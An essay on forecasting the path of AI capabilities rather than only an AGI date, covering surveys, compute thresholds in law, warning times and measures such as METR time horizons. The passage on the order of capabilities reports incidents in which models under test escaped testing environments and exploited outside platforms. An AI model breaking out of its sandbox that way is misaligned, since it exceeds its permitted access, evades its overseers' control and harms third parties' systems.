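# Forecasting the Path of AI Capabilities and Not Only the Arrival Date

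## What an endpoint forecast says and what a path forecast says

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating how the abilities and uses of artificial intelligence (AI) systems will develop over the coming years. Officials use these estimates when they set policy, and investors use them when they decide where to invest. They most often ask when AI will match human beings in all areas, a level that many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). An endpoint forecast gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for one large milestone such as AGI. A path forecast gives predicted values of a measurable quantity at several future times, such as the best score on a test at the end of each of the next five years.

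Endpoint and path forecasts share some terms. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone uses the system for it yet. Researchers measure a capability with a benchmark, a set of problems with a scoring rule. Deployment means building a system into products and workplaces.

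*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers to a spring 2026 questionnaire, which include both an endpoint forecast and a path forecast. The respondents were a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In the endpoint forecast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

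The path forecast was about an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons on software tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of it reaching 8 hours by 2030.

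A reader can test those numbers almost at once, and they offer much more to examine than the year 2050 does. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the gain the experts had expected for the whole year. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means a doubling about every seven months, but growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 means a doubling only every two and a half to three years. Together, the medians imply a sharp slowdown that perhaps no panellist had in mind, since each median comes from a separate question.

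### A date is the first time a path crosses a threshold

A simple relation links the two kinds of forecast. Let X(t) be the value of some measure at time t, and let θ be the threshold, the value that the forecaster takes to mark the milestone. The arrival date T is the first time at which the path reaches the threshold:

T = min { t : X(t) ≥ θ }

If the measure never falls, as with the best score so far, then the milestone has arrived by time t exactly when X(t) has reached θ. So

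P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ θ)

The left-hand side is an endpoint forecast. Calculating the right-hand side requires a path, a threshold, and a statement of how uncertain the forecaster is about both. Anyone who names a date is therefore making a joint claim about a path and a threshold, even if they state neither. If the measure can fall, as a product's share of users can, it may cross the threshold and then drop back below it, so the left-hand probability can be larger than the right-hand one. A path can also level off below θ and never cross it. The Forecasting Research Institute allowed for this by asking for the chance of arrival before 2100 separately from the year.

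An invented example shows what a date alone leaves out. Suppose the time horizon is 1 hour today and the milestone is 64 hours. On the steady path, the horizon doubles every year. On the late-surge path, it doubles every two years until year 4 and every six months after that. On the early-surge path, it doubles every six months until year 2 and every two years after that.

| Year | Steady (hours) | Late surge (hours) | Early surge (hours) |
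|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Three forecasters who each believed a different one of these paths would all forecast arrival in year 6. But for year 4, one would expect AI agents that can handle half a day's work, while another would expect agents that can handle most of a week's work.

Forecasters who agree on the steady path can still give different dates if they use different thresholds. One who thinks 16 hours is enough says year 4, while one who insists on 2,048 hours, about a working year, says year 11. On a path with a constant doubling time D, the date is D × log₂(θ/X(0)), so each doubling of the threshold delays the date by D. A dispute over the threshold therefore matters more when the path is rising slowly around the disputed values. If the surging paths keep their latest rates, going from 64 to 2,048 hours takes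 two and a half more years on the late-surge path and ten more on the early-surge path.

A full probability distribution over dates does not solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster gives equal weight to the three paths, and equal weight to thresholds of 64 and 2,048 hours. The chance of arrival is then one half by year 6, two thirds by the middle of year 9, five sixths by year 11 and certainty by year 16. A colleague who is sure of the steady path, but gives a half chance to a threshold of 64 hours and a sixth each to 362, 2,048 and 65,536 hours, gets exactly the same distribution. From two years of test results, the first forecaster would learn which path the world is on, while the colleague would learn nothing new.

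Two people can expect similar benchmark scores and still put the arrival of AGI decades apart. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmark gains to carry over into wider effects.

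### What counts as arrival

Most endpoint forecasts define their threshold in words, and the definitions vary more than the labels do. Surveys of researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older definition, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), is much easier to meet because machines need only match an ordinary person in most professions. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) took the H to mean "human-level" and required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, also uses "human-level",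 but requires machines to handle all cognitive tasks and no physical ones. Participants in its survey gave a median of 2030. That year isn't comparable to a date for HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because their definition also covers physical work such as plumbing.

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, traces the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

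Other milestones concern what happens inside AI companies. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to research in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Roughly, an AI is a "superhuman AI researcher" if a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than keep the best human team in the world without AI. In November 2026, they forecast that this will likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. An AI could pass either test without anyone outside the company noticing.

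Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI is 2050, although its threshold is similar. The institute's AGI must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If anything, automating all white-collar work is the harder test. Some of the gap arises because the institute waits for a majority of its panel to agree, and some because six months of news came out between the two forecasts. But wording can hardly explain a gap of two decades, so the two groups of forecasters expect different paths.

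Forecasts can also cause confusion because they refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; firms and individuals use it widely; and society begins to change measurably, in productivity, labour markets or national security. These stages can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The gaps may be shorter for AI because software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

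### How far wording moves the answer

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives the clearest measurement of how wording affects forecasts, because the authors randomly assigned different questions to their respondents. In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues took part, of whom 1,714 answered the question about HLMI and 774 the question about full automation of labour. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The authors fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

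That is a gap of 69 years between two milestones that ought to be close together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three published waves, not only in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in the first wave, in 2016, already placed full automation of labour 122 years away.

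Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work for one question and not the other. Or they may have read "automation" as adoption, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

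The way professionals read the results gives the last candidate some support. Sarma and colleagues warn against this kind of mix-up in their review, yet they describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules out that requirement. Elsewhere they attach Müller and Bostrom's easier-to-meet definition of HLMI to the 2047 figure.

The year 2116 is less reliable than 2047 and supports little more than a claim of "many decades". At the 10% level the two milestones are only ten years apart, 2027 against 2037, so most of the disagreement is in the later parts of the curves. About half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them any probability for 2116 comes from the fitted curve and not from an answer. The fitted curves are gamma distributions, which always rise to 100% eventually,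 so they can't represent the view that the milestone may never arrive.

How the question is asked affects the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. The other half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. For HLMI, the forecast from fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040, while the forecast from fixed years reached it after 34, or about 2057. Both groups were describing the same curve, P(T ≤ t), so someone with a settled view of it would give matching answers either way. The twofold difference suggests that many respondents had no such view and came up with an answer on the spot. The survey does not establish which version is more accurate, so its well-known 2047 estimate gives them equal weight.

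No newer figures from this series had appeared by the spring of 2026. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that another wave had taken place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon", but the blog of AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, still had no results from it in May 2026. Citations that date the survey to 2025 refer to the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports the same answers from 2023. The 2047 figure therefore reflects what AI researchers thought in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out.

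## How a wrong path misleads policy when the date is right

Policymakers mostly need a forecast to decide when to start preparing. Laws, testing laboratories and vaccine stockpiles all have a lead time, the time between deciding to put them in place and having them ready. Someone who knew the arrival date T for certain could subtract the lead time L, begin at T − L and ignore the path. But nobody is certain of the date, and few governments will spend heavily because of a forecast date alone. Officials usually wait for a sign that the milestone is close, and the path determines how much time they have left after that sign.

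### Warning time and lead time

Suppose an index of AI capability will reach 100 at the start of 2032, and a country will need a safeguard from then on. On one path the index rises in equal steps from 0 in 2026. On the other it doubles every year.

| Start of year | Equal steps | Yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 17 | 3.1 |
| 2028 | 33 | 6.3 |
| 2029 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 2030 | 67 | 25 |
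| 2031 | 83 | 50 |
| 2032 | 100 | 100 |

The safeguard takes two years to build, and officials begin when they observe a value of 50. The forecast arrival date of 2032 is correct on both paths. On the equal-steps path, officials begin in 2029 and finish in 2031, a year early, but on the doubling path they begin in 2031 and finish in 2033, a year late.

The warning time is the time between the sign and the milestone. Here it is three years on the first path and one year on the second. The safeguard is ready in time only if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. On a path with a constant doubling time D, a sign at the value w gives a warning time of D × log₂(100/w). Officials who expect the index to double every year must therefore start when it reaches 25 to cover the two-year lead time. If the index instead rises in equal steps, it passes 25 in the middle of 2027 and the safeguard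 is ready two and a half years early.

Acting too early usually does less harm than acting too late, but it still does some. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, call this an evidence dilemma: governments may entrench rules that don't work if they respond too soon, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

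Interim readings can even lead officials to abandon a correct date. At the start of 2029, the doubling index stands at 12.5, having gained about 11 points in three years. Extending that gain in a straight line gives an arrival at 100 in about 2053. Two years later, the index stands at 50, having gained 25 points in a year, and the same method gives 2033. The safeguard would also be ready in 2033, so the plan looks sound until the index reaches 100 in 2032.

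Real lead times are often longer than two years. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points out that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that governments' early actions on AI are "at least a year out of step" with progress. The point about stockpiles holds even though Anthropic sells AI and has its own reasons for wanting some rules and not others.

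A forecaster can get the arrival date right and still mislead officials about how much warning they will have. The forecaster may be wrong about what drives progress, the order in which capabilities arrive, the gap between capability and deployment, or the shape of the path.

### The wrong driver: compute thresholds in law

Several lawmakers who wanted to regulate only the most powerful models chose to identify them by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California then used 10²⁶ in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. According to the California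 Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Compute has practical advantages as a legal test because a developer can work it out before training starts and an outsider can roughly check it. The California law requires the department to weigh both points when it reviews the definition.

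But a threshold set at a fixed number of operations also depends on an unstated forecast, because it will continue to identify the most capable models only if companies keep getting more capability by using more compute. Lawyers reading the Californian act expected that to happen. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, warned that more models could cross the threshold as computing technology advanced and investment continued, so the law might eventually apply to more developers than its drafters had in mind.

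On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. This fits badly with the expectation described above. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates had assumed far more compute, and that algorithmic progress had outpaced the growth of raw compute.

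Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. It tracks capability more closely than physical compute does, but the law counts only physical compute. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C operations today needs C/gᵗ after t years. With an illustrative threefold yearly fall, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ after a little more than two years. The European line is a tenth of the Californian one, so at that rate it would cover a given capability for about two years longer. Kaplan's statement does not imply that the frontier Claude models are below the European line.

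The error has probably done less damage in California than the figure alone suggests. A company counts as a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above 10²⁶, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", so the strongest Claude models may well be above the line. Anthropic would then still have to meet the duties that apply to the company, but the duties that come with each new frontier model would not apply to the Claude models below the line. A rival that kept all its models under 10²⁶ would escape both sets of duties, however capable the models were.

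Proposals for international agreements may depend even more heavily on compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of Plan A, under which AI developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly. The planners reasoned that sharing would be safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If a frontier model needs much less compute than they assumed, clusters too small to monitor become dangerous sooner. Another forum member concluded that a pause could not last as long because covert projects would be easier.

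Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post, qualifies the claim by saying that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the efficiency gains of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. A model equal to Fable 5.0 would then still need 10²⁶ operations, and a stronger one would need more. These numbers are an outsider's guesses, but by this reasoning the compute threshold for monitoring has to fall every year, and planners need to know how fast.

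A fixed compute threshold can also catch weak models. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", startups included. That will happen if compute becomes cheap enough for small companies to use 10²⁵ operations on models far behind the frontier. Kaplan and Sacks may therefore both be right, because the same threshold can miss a strong model that uses compute efficiently and catch a weak one that wastes it.

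Anthropic's June framework is meant to address both problems. It would cover only developers that cross the 10²⁵ compute threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small startup would therefore be exempt regardless of what it trained. The framework also acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

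California's lawmakers expected their number to become outdated, so they required the California Department of Technology to review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. However, the department committed to reading public comments only if they arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. It can still consider the disclosure on its own initiative, but it can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass.

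### The wrong order of capabilities

Two forecasters can agree on when machines will be able to do everything but disagree about what they will do first. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents gave even odds that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2031 and prove new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals by about 2060. But mathematics came first. By December 2026, AI models had solved several well-known open problems in mathematics, and no machine yet did the whole of a retail salesperson's job. The survey question also required the machine to choose its own theorems, so a strict judge might say the milestone is still ahead, though few people would now put it three decades away.

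A labour ministry that took the 2016 order seriously would have worried first about drivers and shop workers, and might have encouraged their children to take up analytical desk work. Those children needed to know which kinds of work machines would be able to do first, so it makes no difference to them whether the survey's date for full automation turns out to be right.

The order in which AI gains capabilities affects security in a different way. Finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders must also repair each flaw and get every user to install the repair. If AI can find and exploit flaws two years before it can repair them reliably, those two years will be dangerous. There may be no such period if reliable repair comes first. A forecast that gives only the year in which AI can do all programming work would be the same in both cases. Sarma and colleagues make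 the related recommendation that officials judge a new capability by whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders, not by its novelty.

California has already had to respond to a mistake about the order of events. Much AI regulation imposes duties at release, on the assumption that a model can do serious harm outside the company only after the company deploys it. In 2026, models under test did harm before release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The governor's recommendations, published in November, would require independent testing at every stage from training onwards and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53 had partly covered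 the danger by requiring companies to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but it did not provide for a model that broke into someone else's systems during an evaluation.

Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 made a similar error when they misjudged the biological risk levels that companies would assign to their models.

### The wrong gap between capability and deployment

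Infrastructure planners need to know how many people will use a system and how much electricity and equipment each use will take. A capability forecast does not give those numbers, and around 2000 the American power industry got them badly wrong.

Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* in May 1999 that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and found the 8% figure roughly eight times too high. George W. Bush still repeated it in a campaign speech on energy in 2000. Over the following decade, power companies added more than 200 gigawatts of gas-fired plant, equal to about a quarter of the country's generating capacity in 2000. Electricity sales grew by only about a tenth in that time, and data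 centres were using about 2% of the total in 2010. NRG and Mirant, two large independent generating companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2003.

One magazine article does not explain all of this, because deregulation and cheap gas also gave companies good reasons to build. They would have built many of the plants without any talk of the internet. Still, the case shows how a forecast can be right about what people will use a technology for and wrong about the infrastructure it will need. Huber and Mills correctly expected Americans to move much of their work, shopping and entertainment online, but they missed how quickly computing equipment would become more efficient. That trend continued for years. Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, with only 6% more electricity.

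Planners who had learned from the 2000s to ignore such forecasts would later have built too little. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres' share of American electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, as companies installed servers for AI.

The delay between a capability's arrival and its widespread adoption matters for some policies and hardly at all for others. One person with access to a model may be enough to start an epidemic or attack a hospital's computers, so safeguards against misuse have to be ready when the capability exists. Unemployment rises only when many employers have adopted the technology. Sarma and colleagues suggest timing safety measures by what AI systems can do, and workforce measures by effects officials can observe in the labour market, such as lost jobs and changes in productivity. A government that used a single AGI date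 for both would probably get at least one of them wrong. Its safeguards would come too late if it waited for the economic effects, and its retraining programmes would come years too early if it acted on the first laboratory result.

### The wrong shape: steady or sudden

The worked example compared a steady path with one that seems to explode at the end, and recent data show changes of pace large enough to matter for that comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use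 of reinforcement learning.

A later and sharper break appeared in pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model (one that has been through only the first stage of training) predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published this measure for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The new rate is about seven times as fast, so nine months bring as much improvement as more than five years did before. The steeper line rests on few models because it covers less than a year, and all the figures come from one company's models on text from its own code. But an official who had extended the earlier line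 would have badly underestimated the improvement within months.

These two measures put the break in the trend almost two years apart. Figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's essay help explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can raise a model's abilities without changing the base model's loss. The surge of 2024 and 2025 therefore showed up in the ECI, while the loss curve kept its old slope.

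Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the difficulty is more basic, because no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, Lewis argues, a forecaster cannot say whether progress is steady or sudden, and the apparent shape of a path may come from the measure rather than from the capability being measured. For example, the doubling path in the worked example becomes a straight line when the logarithm of the index is plotted.

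Lewis's objection counts heavily against claims such as "progress is exponential" or "this model was a small step", but much less against the calculation about the safeguard. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the number given to each level but not the date on which AI reaches it. On the doubling path, a year separates the first AI that can find serious flaws in a bank's software from the first that can rob the bank unaided, whether the forecaster labels those levels 50 and 100 or uses other numbers. Officials don't need to know the true shape of progress if they can estimate how long AI will take to get from one recognisable level to another.

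Faster progress also makes slow procedures less useful. Yearly reviewers would measure the doubling index at 50 one year and 100 the next, and would miss every value in between. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Anthropic proposes that developers publish risk reports every six months at first, and more often if progress accelerates. Agreeing in advance on a value that triggers action helps only if somebody measures often enough to notice when the index reaches it.

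### When the date, or the form, matters more

For some decisions, a date is enough. A government considering a power station with a forty-year life, or a training programme that takes ten years to pay off, cares more about whether AI will transform the economy within that time than about how. The date also matters more than the path when it is very near. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, and that events could then overtake much of the preparation their report recommends. If preparing takes longer than the time left before the milestone, no warning sign can come early enough, and the only useful responses are to start at once or to prepare faster. Other decisions depend on neither the date nor the path. The same report, for example, advises continuing to invest in innovation whatever one believes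 about timelines.

A forecaster can also learn something useful from a path that is almost certainly wrong. Holden Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) defends the Bio Anchors model on these grounds. The model estimates when developers will have enough compute to produce transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on difficult tasks. Karnofsky thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI this way, and he expects narrow systems to prove valuable at a limited set of tasks first. But if brute force would work by a certain year, and developers will use a cleverer method if they find one, the estimate gives a rough latest date. The argument holds as long as the modeled path is possible and slower than the real one.

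A latest date of this kind can persuade a government that the subject deserves attention within the working lives of its present officials, but they can't use it to decide when to start on a safeguard, because the true date may be much earlier. If the modeller underestimates algorithmic progress, the date is still a valid upper bound but a looser one, which makes it even less useful.

Another objection to detailed paths is that they contain more claims. If a forecast makes four independent claims, about the driver, the order, the deployment gap and the shape, and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 41%. Yet a vivid story can seem more convincing than a bare date. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky concedes that being specific about the future can bias the person who imagines it. He advises imagining several futures,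 not staking everything on a single forecast, and asking of each possibility whether anything rules it out.

That advice suits the safeguard problem well. The officials in the example can ask whether anything rules out the doubling path, without deciding which of the two paths is correct. If nothing rules it out, they can compare the drawbacks of starting at 25 with those of being a year late. Of the four claims, only the warning time has to be right for this decision, so a forecaster who supplies it can be vague about the rest. The objection therefore applies much more to elaborate year-by-year narratives than to a few well-chosen intermediate values.

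A commenter on the blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective on Bio Anchors argued that people before the industrial revolution would have gained more from foreseeing what it would look like, and which industries would benefit first, than from predicting when it would happen. The commenter thought that most of the value in forecasting comes from finding new questions rather than giving well-calibrated answers to old ones, and that whoever first formed the concept of AGI did more useful work than nearly everyone who has since estimated its date.

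The history of the British cotton industry gives the argument some support. Machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, decades before they took over weaving. Cheap yarn made handloom weavers prosperous and drew many more people into the trade, which the power loom then ruined. A family that knew the order of events would have known to treat the good years as temporary, which they could not have learned from a date for "the industrial revolution". But knowing the order alone would not have been enough. A weaver in 1700 who foresaw everything about the power loom except its date might have kept his children out of a trade that still had more than a century to run.

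## Choosing what to forecast: compute, capability and deployment measures

A forecaster who wants to give intermediate values must first choose a quantity to forecast, and a correct forecast of a poorly chosen quantity can be useless. For example, training compute may grow exactly as predicted without anyone foreseeing what the resulting models can do, and test scores may rise as predicted while few businesses change how they work. AI forecasters mostly choose among seven measures.

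| Measure | Unit | Who publishes it, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP | Some developers, at release; outside estimators for the rest |
| Benchmark score | Share of problems solved | Developers and testers, at most releases |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Points | Epoch AI, as new scores come in |
| Time horizon | Human working time | METR, irregularly and for selected models |
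| Log-perplexity | Average per token of text | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the first time in late 2026 |
| Uplift | Speed-up factor | Occasional studies and company reports |
| Revenue and adoption | Money, or share of firms or people | Quarterly for listed companies; surveys vary |

### Training compute

Developers can read their training compute from their own records, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. The standard estimate for a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When a developer discloses neither number, outsiders instead estimate compute from how many chips the developer probably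 used, for how long, and how close to full speed they ran.

Compute estimates are scarcest for the models that matter most. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026, taking most compute figures from Epoch AI. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that outsiders' guesses for closed models were often too high.

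Compute measures what goes into a model. Compute forecasts suit a chip maker or an electricity company, and data centres take so long to build that forecasters can see part of compute's path in advance. To get from compute to capability, a forecaster must also predict algorithmic progress and how much compute people will use each time they run the model. Costa points to evidence that tests with a fixed limit on this running compute can understate some models' capabilities and even change how the models rank.

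### Benchmark scores and how the ECI joins them

A single benchmark's score is easy to understand, but it measures differences in capability only over a narrow range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would probably both score too high on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, for the results to distinguish them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. A forecaster who extends the steep middle of a benchmark's score curve will soon predict a score above 100%.

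Testers then bring in a harder benchmark, which breaks the series. When Humanity's Last Exam was released, the best model scored 13.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. Nobody can tell from those scores how much harder the exam is than MMLU, an earlier test that covers many of the same subjects. Costa tried to link MMLU to its successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems that had taken both. In percentage points, a one-point gain on MMLU went with a 1.3-point gain on MMLU-Pro. The ratio was almost exactly one on a log-odds scale and nearly two on a logarithmic scale. With only six systems and no agreed scale, the link is very uncertain.

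Epoch AI's index gets around the break by using models that have taken several tests. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Suppose α is 2 for two benchmarks, and a model scores 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. Its capability is then one unit above the first difficulty and one unit below the second, so the benchmarks are two units apart. A newer model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark is one unit more capable than the old model. Even if the newer model was never tested on the easier benchmark, the equation predicts that it would score 98% there.

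Ho and colleagues estimated all the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three scores or fewer because these tie the benchmarks together poorly. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would fit equally well, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The zero point and the size of the unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI's published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses different ones. On that index, o3 scores 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 148.5, while Anthropic's internal version puts it at 149. Someone who forecasts "an ECI of 165" should specify which version they mean.

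The method gives each model a single capability score, but models are better at some tasks than others. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and fall short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tend to do the opposite. An ECI forecast could therefore be right on average but badly wrong about coding, the ability that matters most for speeding up AI research. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them. Since developers train their models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test, the index may also rise faster than ability at work that benchmarks don't cover.

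An ECI point is hard to interpret by itself. Ho and colleagues therefore matched capabilities on their own scale to METR's time horizons and found a close fit (R² = 0.85), in which a model with capability C has a time horizon of about exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. The conversion makes the index easier to interpret, but it also brings in any error in METR's measurements.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

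The time horizon uses a unit that a layperson can understand, the time a person would need to do a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the AI agents' tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. If every human attempt failed or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours.

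Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

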